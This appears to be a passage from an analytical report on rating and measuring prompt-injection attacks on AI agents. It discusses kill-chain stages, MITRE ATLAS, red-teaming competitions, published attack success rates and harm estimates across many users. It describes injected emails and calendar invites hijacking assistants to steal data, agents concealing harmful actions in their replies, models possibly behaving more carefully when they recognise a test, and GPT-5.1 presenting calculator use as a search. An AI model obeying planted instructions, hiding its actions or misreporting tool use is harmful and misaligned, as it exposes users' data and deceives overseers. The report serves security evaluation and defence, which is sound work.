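The Gemini ratings give vendors a good reason not to treat an attack as worse just because it has more stages. An attacker takes the same route to switch on the lights as to open the windows, from a calendar invitation to the assistant's controls for the home. Nassi and colleagues rate the first outcome high and the second critical, because an open window could let somebody photograph the victim at home.

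Short attacks can also do great harm. Schneier and colleagues list a January 2026 attack on Notion AI, an assistant in a workplace program, that stole personnel data in only three stages. The stranger's attack on Ana took two stages, and would have taken the same two if the stranger had asked for her whole mailbox.

A long chain of stages is not necessarily reassuring, because an analyst may see five stages where the attacker met only one or two real obstacles. In the Zoom attack, a single meeting title got the text into the model, changed the assistant's role, named the app to open and specified the outcome. The attacker only had to send an invitation. Persistence took no extra effort, since calendar entries stay in calendars.

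Analysts may not agree on the stages. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, points out that people use "privilege escalation" both for getting the model to do what it would otherwise refuse and for misusing permissions the agent already holds. Ana's theft is the second kind, and EchoLeak mostly was too. McHugh counts both kinds as escalation but records them separately. He also classes the Gemini assistant's use of its Android permissions as escalation, whereas Schneier and colleagues call it lateral movement. The two accounts describe the same events, but a rating based on the number of stages could differ between them.

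McHugh divides an attack into seven components instead of seven stages. One is the return channel, the path by which stolen data reaches the attacker. Schneier and colleagues include it in the final stage, but it deserves a separate line in a rater's notes because data theft fails without it.

Stage analysis is more useful for judging a product than for ranking attacks. Schneier and colleagues argue that an application open to injection is less risky if it has no lasting memory, no route to other systems and no powerful tools. This is reasonable if other conditions are equal. After a report, a vendor could use stage analysis to decide which permissions to review, and base the severity rating on the harm the attacker could do.

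### Multiplying the odds

A kill chain contains no probabilities, but it seems to invite a calculation. If an analyst knew how often attackers get past each stage, multiplying the figures should give the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The arithmetic is sound only if each figure is conditional, meaning that it applies to attacks that have already got through the earlier stages. For the theft of Ana's invoice:

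P(theft) = P(email reaches the model) × P(model obeys, given that the email reached it) × P(invoice leaves, given that the model obeyed)

Suppose her vendor tests 1,000 different malicious emails. The mail filter lets 200 of them (20%) through. In a separate test with the filter switched off, the assistant obeys 100 of the 1,000 (10%). Multiplying the two rates gives 2%, so if nothing else would stop the attack, the vendor might report that 20 of the emails would succeed.

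The vendor has used the wrong second figure, because the 10% describes all the emails, including the crude ones that the filter would have stopped. Wording that gets an email past the filter may also make the model more likely to obey it. If 50 of the 100 emails that the assistant obeyed were among the 200 that got past the filter, the conditional figure is 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the chance of success is 5%, two and a half times the vendor's estimate. The vendor's estimate can also be too high, if the tricks that get a message past the filter make it harder for the model to follow.

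Merged stages produce a much larger error. Suppose an attack has five stages, each of which succeeds half the time when measured separately. If the stages were independent, the attack would succeed about 3% of the time. But if one instruction triggers all five stages, so that the model either completes them all or ignores the instruction, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, because each stage after the first has a conditional probability of 100%.

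An analyst also has to leave out any stage the attack doesn't need. The stranger who sent Ana's invoice never wanted to send further orders, so including a 10% chance of establishing command and control would wrongly divide the estimate by ten. If an attacker has several possible routes, a single chain describes only one of them and understates the total chance of success. It is safest to run the complete attack many times, count how often it reaches its goal, and then use the stages to find where the failed attempts stopped.

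### The argument over the word "malware"

Schneier and colleagues compare promptware with malware because they think "prompt injection" makes a campaign sound like a single bug. In their view, injection only gets the attacker in, much as a malicious attachment does, and it can't be fully prevented in current language models. They want defenders to assume the attacker will get in and to focus on the later stages. The comparison also lets security teams use familiar terms, such as "spyware" for the Zoom attack and "worm" for text that an email assistant copies into the messages it sends.

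*Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), the security company Kodem's review of the five-stage version, accepts the advice but objects to the comparison. Kodem argues that promptware has no program for a scanner to find and that it spreads through people's working routines. Whether it persists depends on what the agent retrieves, and what it can do depends on the agent's permissions. Kodem prefers to describe these attacks as exploits against agentic applications, with language as the payload.

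Kodem's more practical objection is that a vendor who believes attackers gain privileges by jailbreaking the model, or overcoming its refusals, may focus on training the model to refuse more often. Kodem places the real boundary in the software around the model, which decides what each tool may do, limits access to files and networks, and asks a person to approve actions that can't be undone. Kodem sells software that enforces such limits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Ana's case supports it because her assistant didn't have to break any rule to send the invoice.

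The malware comparison fits some attacks much better than others. It suits the worm, which copies itself from one victim to the next, and the ChatGPT attack in which the assistant kept fetching new instructions from a web page. But half of the 36 cases had no persistence, and 25 never spread beyond where they started. For those, "malware" adds little to a plain statement of what the agent read and did. Detection also differs, because Lockheed Martin's method relied on intruders reusing tools and infrastructure that defenders could learn to recognise, whereas an attacker can reword a paragraph in seconds. For this reason, Kodem recommends logging the agent's actions rather than looking for suspicious text, and McHugh would label attacks by the tool and effect the attacker wants.

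Kodem also finds the evidence uneven because some of it comes from news stories and blog posts. One of the paper's examples of financial harm supports this complaint. In 2025 a cryptocurrency trading agent called AiXBT lost about $105,000 after an attacker got into its control panel and queued commands there. Because the attacker had that access, the theft is weak evidence that a stranger's message can hijack an agent.

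The February revision addressed part of the review by adding two stages and many more cases, but it still has no rules that would lead two analysts to classify an incident the same way. Its reconnaissance stage also begins after the attacker's text has reached the model, so it doesn't cover the preparation that Kodem thought was missing, such as choosing a target and adapting the text to a particular model.

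### MITRE ATLAS

A rater who wants standard names for an attacker's methods can use ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims, and links them to defences and case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in autumn 2025, with new entries on agents. MITRE (2026) has since expanded it. The promptware chain has only seven stages and is much quicker to apply, but it is less specific than ATLAS. Its "initial access" stage covers everything from a meeting title to a poisoned web page.

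In February, MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE's researchers matched known attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, charted the order in which attackers used them, and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that many of the attacks relied on. A defence at one chokepoint could stop several attacks at once, but an analyst working through one report at a time might not notice these shared techniques.

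Unlike catalogues that include stages, *SoK* (2026), an October survey of injection techniques, leaves out persistence, lateral movement and command and control because they belong to an attack's life cycle. It also leaves out data theft, which it treats as a goal. An analyst can use its classification to help decide whether two malicious emails use the same technique, but not to determine what either email could do to Ana.

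ATLAS also assigns each technique a maturity label based on how strong the evidence is that it works. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The label helps a rater separate laboratory results from better-established threats, but it sets no minimum success rate, so a technique that worked on only one attempt in a hundred can still qualify.

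## Measuring how often an attack works

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. If Ana's assistant obeys one malicious email in fifty, for example, the rate is 2%. The rate depends on which emails, mailbox and version of the assistant the testers chose, what they counted as obeying, and how many times they tried. Different choices could have given the same assistant a rate of 0.5% or 50%, so a rater who finds a success rate in a vulnerability report should ask how it was measured.

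### Seven rates for one model

An unusual number of attack success rates have been published for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often attacks on it succeeded in a public competition, and again when the researchers reran a selection of the competition's successful attacks. Anthropic tested it as a browser agent against an automated attacker that adjusts its attacks in response to feedback. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

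| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Browser agent, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Browser agent, without safeguards | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |

The last rate is 126 times the first, so a vendor could honestly advertise a rate of 0.5% while a finder reports 63% for the same model, also honestly.

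The two browser rates in the table come from the same test, so the drop from 8.0% to 1.4% is a fair measure of how much the safeguards helped. The 1.4% is not comparable with the competition's 0.5%, because the tasks, the attackers and the definition of success all differed, and no calculation can separate their effects afterwards. Comparing the two could mislead a reader into concluding that safeguards make an agent easier to hijack.

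Attacks on the same model can succeed much more often in one task than in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked as a coding agent. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The coding result would not help someone rate a flaw in a browser assistant.

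A model's name is also not enough to identify what somebody tested. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI systems, reports that the second version resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the first.

### What counts as a success

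Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer in eight. Each participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker, who wrote one of the messages, wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

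In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, had the highest overall success rate, at 8.5%. It carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but in nearly half of those cases its reply failed to conceal it. Whether an unconcealed action counts as a failed attack depends on the harm. A user who learns that a deadline email has vanished can go and find it. If Ana's summary mentioned that her invoice had gone to a stranger, the stranger would still have the invoice, so someone rating this flaw should use the higher figure.

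The choice of denominator matters just as much. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divide successes by attempts, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%, whereas dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

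An earlier and larger contest has the same complication. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate in the results is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, which presumably contained several attempts each.

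Direct injections in that contest succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. Most of that gap came from forbidden actions, such as using a tool in a way the agent's instructions prohibited, where the rates were 4.2% for direct injections and 36.8% for indirect ones. A vendor that tested only direct injections typed by its users would have missed most of the danger to someone like Ana.

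Success rates also vary widely with the attacker's goal. CAISI tested five goals on an agent built on the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but running a malicious program succeeded often and stealing the files succeeded rarely. A rater should therefore use the rate for the reported outcome instead of the average. CAISI warns against dismissing the file theft because of its low rate, since a successful theft would do so much damage.

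### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A benchmark of old attacks mostly measures whether a vendor has dealt with those attacks. CAISI's tests, published in January 2025, show that the results can be misleading. The tests used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. In the office setting, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the model being tested, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

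The 81% figure is more trustworthy than many similar figures because CAISI developed the attacks on one random set of tasks and tested them on tasks it had kept back. This meant it could not pick the combinations that had happened to work. The same attacks also did well in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's product.

Google's researchers similarly found that several defences for its Gemini models substantially cut the success of simple, fixed attacks but held up less well against adaptive ones, SecurityBrief reports. Dziemian and colleagues point to other research in which adaptive attacks easily passed defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks are a poor measure of how susceptible a system is. The company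 therefore strengthens each attack before testing it on conversations the attacker has never seen.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests because human participants tailor their attacks to a target, as criminals do. Participants in the 2026 competition found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that beat the strongest models usually worked on the weaker ones too. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks selected for beating Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable Chinese model, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that tests its agent with attacks developed against a weaker model can therefore see every attack fail even though the agent is vulnerable to others.

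### Trying more than once

The stranger can write to Ana every night. If each email had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* emails would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each email has a one in fifty chance of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty emails succeeds would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. In published results, the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than this formula predicts.

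| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

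The likely explanation is that an average rate mixes easy cases with hard ones. Suppose an attack always works in one mailbox out of fifty, perhaps because of how its owner has set up the assistant, and never works in the other 49. An attacker who picks a mailbox at random then has a 2% chance of success, whether they send the email once or a thousand times. "One in fifty" for Ana's assistant could describe this situation or one in which every attempt has a 2% chance of working in any mailbox. Resending the email helps the stranger only in the second case, where it helps a great deal. Her vendor can find out which case applies by sending each test email to each test mailbox many times and reporting the results for each mailbox.

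Repetition can also help an attacker more than the formula implies, if each failure shows how to improve the next attempt. The 2025 contest produced a benchmark of 4,700 attacks that had already worked on some model. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly every scenario. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of proven attacks, and would overstate the danger from one starting from nothing.

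### The newest figures from the laboratories

AI companies publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's figures improved quickly during 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% after one attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark and still near zero after 100. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's biggest improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was in resisting injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

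Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on the coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time for Claude Fable 5, from June, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. A rater would need to know whether 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts did. In the first case, an attacker who used all 200 attempts would succeed about 56% of the time, assuming each attempt had an equal and independent chance. In the second case, the agent is far safer.

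OpenAI's published success rates are lower for direct attacks than for indirect ones, though a vendor of mail assistants would want the reverse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%. The indirect rates for two sister models, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. For GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October results as "robustness", which is 100% minus the success rate. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. That would be an improvement of about a quarter over GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI used the same tests both times.

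The 2.9% for GPT-6 Sol and the 2.0% for Opus 5 don't show which model is more secure, because they come from different tests. OpenAI ran its own attacks in its own environments, while Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts in a different set of tasks. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figure is not the probability that an attacker will breach a real product, and the same is true of Gray Swan's.

According to Google's own 2025 figures, reported by SecurityWeek, the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The newer Gemini 4 Carbon seems much harder to attack. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by PromptArmor, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, says it is the only known benchmark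 with a successful attack on that model. If that is right, the model's zero scores on other benchmarks were due partly to their choice of attacks.

Safeguards around the model lower these rates but don't stop every attack. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A rater should use a figure measured with the same safeguards as the product, because a rate measured with Anthropic's safeguards on is a poor guide to another company's agent that uses the same model without them. The figures also go out of date within months, so anyone rating an agent built on Fable 5.2 should start from Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which has a separate part on injection in agents, as listed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

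### Allowing for chance

Suppose Ana's vendor sends the assistant 100 malicious emails and it obeys two. The measured rate is 2%, but another 100 emails might easily have produced no successes, or five. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The range is 0.2% to 7.0% for two successes in 100, and 1.2% to 3.1% for 20 successes in 1,000, the same rate.

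These ranges come from the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, which most statistical software includes. For large samples with plenty of successes, a simpler formula comes close, where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of trials:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

It breaks down when successes are few. For two in 100, it puts the lower end of the range below zero.

When an attack fails in every trial, the measured rate is zero and the simple formula gives a range with no width, as if the vendor were certain. The usual remedy is the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, so after *n* failures in a row, a rater can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A hundred failed trials therefore cannot exclude a rate of 3%. Excluding Ana's rate of one in fifty takes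 about 150 trials without a success, and excluding one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

For Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the success rate. This is an excellent result for a browser agent, but the true rate could still be higher than the one in fifty in the case of Ana's lost invoice. The notes on Mythos Preview record one success in 148 browser attacks without safeguards and none with them. These results give a range of 0.02% to 3.7% without safeguards and an upper limit of 2.0% with them. A difference of one success is too small to show that the safeguards had any effect.

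If a triage engineer tries a finder's attack email ten times and nothing happens, the finder may still be right, because an attack that works 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row. This matters most when a vendor requires a minimum level of reproducibility, as OpenAI does.

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, which is often untrue in tests of agents. Anthropic's browser test gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment and calculated each rate from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. With 2,200 attempts, a rate of 1.4% has a range of roughly 0.9% to 1.9%. But if every environment received all 100 attempts, those 2,200 covered only 22 environments. The 31 or so successes could have come from a single badly defended environment or from all 22, and the calculated range would be the same.

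The competition's ranges are narrower still. Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a range of 4.68% to 4.96%. But a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. One person produced the most widely successful group of near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, the rate could have fallen outside the range.

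### From the test to the field

Unlike the stranger who wrote to Ana, participants in the 2026 competition could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger would have to guess both, so the competition's rates are too high in this respect. Dziemian and colleagues go further and call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message.

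That is true of the participants' access, but not of their skill or persistence. The rates average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners and people testing an idea, so a capable attacker would do better than the average. The prize pool came to about $86 per participant, and someone who wanted the merger documents in a law firm's mailbox would have a much stronger reason to keep working on one target. Participants also could not continue the conversation after the agent's first response, as a patient attacker sometimes can. The published rates may therefore understate how often a determined expert would succeed.

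Contest rules can also raise the measured success rate. The 2025 contest awarded prizes partly for the total number of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse a working attack wherever it succeeded. OpenAI's o3 model was added to that contest late, after participants had practised for weeks, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its rate.

A finder's report usually describes the attack that worked and leaves out the ones that didn't. If the finder tried 200 wordings and recorded a video of the last, the video proves that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it works. Even that wording may have succeeded by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A rate calculated from the run in which the finder discovered the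 attack is therefore too high. Evaluators can avoid this bias with little effort by keeping the wording fixed and counting successes in fresh trials.

The success rate measured in a test account can be higher or lower than the rate in real use. A malicious email stands out in a mailbox of five messages, but Ana's has hundreds, and the assistant may never reach the stranger's email or may give it little weight. Simulated tools also lack the spam filters that real mail passes through. The measured rate may instead be too low if the model recognises a test and behaves more carefully. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) raises this concern about tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to injection tests.

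An attack's success rate in the laboratory is usually higher than its rate against the product when the vendor runs monitoring that outsiders cannot see. The vendor may block suspicious senders, hold back unusual outgoing mail or suspend an account after repeated alarms, and a test of the bare model includes none of these defenses. The difference matters most for rates after 100 or 200 attempts, since a real attacker might not get that many. A finder who tests the live product can get a rate that is too low, because the vendor's systems may detect the early attempts and block the rest. That rate would understate the risk from an attacker whose first email works.

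A model's low attack success rate also doesn't show that every product built on it is secure. VentureBeat describes an attack in which PromptArmor got Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to send out private data through an internet address the product allowed. The attack worked with Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest rate in the 2026 competition. That competition measured how often models obeyed planted instructions in 37 scored scenarios, none of which tested Cowork's list of permitted addresses.

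If a vendor replaces the model without telling anyone, finders and customers may keep quoting a success rate that no longer applies. If a company had switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the share of the competition's selected attacks that worked would have fallen by almost two-thirds. A finder should record the date of every trial, and the version if the product displays one. If the vendor can't reproduce an attack a month later, those dates can help show whether the finder was mistaken or the agent has changed.

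## Estimating harm across many users

An attack's success rate is the chance that it works when one agent reads one piece of content. Ana's vendor has many customers, so a flaw that would probably never harm her may still harm other customers every week. FIRST leaves the number of customers out of CVSS, so the vendor has to estimate the total harm separately.

The calculation starts from exposures. An exposure is one occasion on which an agent in use reads an attacker's content. If *n* is the number of exposures and *p* is the success rate, then:

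Expected compromises = n × p

As with repeated attempts on one person, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^n if the exposures are independent. The expected number of compromises is the same whether or not they are independent.

If an attack works 0.1% of the time and a vendor's assistants read 10,000 emails containing it, the vendor should expect ten compromises. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995%.

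One equation gives the average number of harmful answers, and the other gives the chance of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They correctly calculate an average of one harmful answer a day, but they also treat the chance of at least one on a given day as roughly 1. That chance is about 63%, because some days have two or more harmful answers and others have none. Multiplying *n* by *p* approximates it well only when the result is well below 1.

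### A published rate and an assumed exposure

Anthropic reports that a single attack attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Angell and colleagues write that language models are part of daily life for "millions of users", so one million is a plausible customer base for a popular mail assistant. The number of malicious emails those customers' assistants would read in a year is unknown, and all three exposure figures in this table are assumed.

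| Assumed exposures in a year | Expected compromises at 0.2% | Expected compromises at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one user in 1,000 has one) | 2 | 31 |
| 100,000 (one user in ten has one) | 200 | 3,100 |
| 1,000,000 (every user has one) | 2,000 | 31,000 |

Choosing the weaker model multiplies the total by about 15, but moving from the first row to the last multiplies it by 1,000. The totals are probably too high for an ordinary attacker, because the benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that testers selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic also tested its own models without the extra safeguards in its products.

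A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that harm across many users will be low. After an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Anthropic's browser extension, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the result as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

### How many different people an attack reaches

An average success rate of 1% can mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of compromising any given user, or that attempts always succeed against 1% of users, perhaps because of an unusual setting, and never against the rest. The one-in-fifty rate for Ana's assistant is ambiguous in the same way. In the first case, 100 independent attempts on each user will compromise about 63% of users. In the second, the same attempts will compromise only 1%.

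With 10,000 users, the attacker makes a million attempts in either case, and about 10,000 succeed. Those successes fall on about 6,340 people if everyone shares the risk, but on the same 100 people, each robbed 100 times, if only a few are vulnerable. The vendor could protect those 100 by finding and changing the setting, but reducing a risk that everyone shares would require changing the model or what the assistant is allowed to do.

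An average attack success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, 0.54% of attacks succeeded when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning and without added safeguards. The tests covered 14 scenarios with 200 attempts in each, so about 15 attacks succeeded. All of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The average would understate the risk to a customer whose work resembled that scenario.

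Two agents with the same average can also differ in how widely attacks succeed. In Anthropic's coding tests, 0.41% of attempts succeeded against both a configuration of Opus 5 and one of Claude Mythos 5, but the successes came from eight of the 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 11 for Mythos 5. Neither count measures the share of customers who are vulnerable, because the testers built the scenarios rather than sampling them at random from customers' work. But a vendor that reports both the share of attempts and the share of scenarios gives a rater some idea of whether the weakness is general or confined to a few situations.

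### When everyone is vulnerable at once

Customers of one assistant usually share the same model and receive the same updates, so their risks are correlated. Suppose an update to Ana's assistant has a one-in-1,000 chance of making every copy obey a particular email, and otherwise leaves every copy immune. If 10,000 customers receive the email, the expected number of compromises is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 10,000.

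With independent exposures, the number of compromises would nearly always fall between 4 and 17. The shared update lowers the chance of at least one compromise from 99.995% to 0.1%, but makes the worst case a thousand times the average. A vendor that planned for ten victims would not be ready for that many. When customers share a model, the expected number of compromises doesn't show how bad a single failure could be, so that needs a separate estimate.

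A model update can introduce a new fault across the whole user base on the day of release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such fault, "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. No attacker was involved, and the fault appeared in only a small fraction of conversations.

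Attackers can exploit this uniformity without choosing victims. Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. Uniformity also helps defenders, because a vendor that turned on a safeguard for everybody would protect all its customers at once. In Anthropic's browser tests, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded once the testers enabled auto mode, which checks both what the model reads and what it tries to do.

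Most products fall between the two extremes because customers share a model but have different mailboxes, settings and tools. It is convenient to start by assuming that exposures are independent, and a rater who uses the formula for "at least one" should state that assumption next to the result.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A vendor that tests 1,000 attacks may never see the one in 100,000 that would work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from small tests to much larger numbers of queries. The method first estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query that fails in an ordinary test might still work once in 10,000 tries.

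The next step is to fit a trend to the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Each probability *p* becomes a score, −ln(−ln p), and the scores of the most dangerous queries tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous query in 100 works one time in 10^4, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works one time in 10^3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would work about 0.56% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 2.1% of the time.

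Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that close. The method underestimated that query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they give a vendor false confidence.

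They also forecast the aggregate risk, or the chance that at least one of many queries succeeds when each has its own probability:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This method drops the earlier formula's assumption that every exposure is equally dangerous. With 1,000 test queries, its forecasts of aggregate risk were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. An error of 20 times could still easily move a flaw between "ignore" and "repair tonight".

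The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so an unlucky test set can skew them. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and assumed that real queries would come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. To apply the method to an agent, a vendor could replace the queries with malicious emails, but it would need a sample that resembled the emails its customers will receive, and attackers will change their emails once the old ones stop working.

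Other researchers have reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the probabilities themselves. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then sample answers from it. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a success. This correction, known as importance sampling, lets them estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

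The method requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor may have but an outside finder usually won't. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If rewording a malicious email has a similar effect, the rate measured for one version is a poor guide to the rate for the next.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare bad behaviour from a model's answers alone. The researchers find prompts that produce moderately bad behaviour, search near those for prompts that produce worse behaviour, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. If a tenth of prompts pass the first of four thresholds, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the final behaviour has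 a probability of one in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models produced excessively long answers. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. They removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and counted how many of the new replies contained misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they compared the forecast with its actual behaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, far smaller than for forecasts from artificial queries.

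The largest error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The simulation forecast only 11 of the 20 behaviours more accurately than an assumption that the previous model's rates would continue, though its advantage was clearer where rates had changed a lot.

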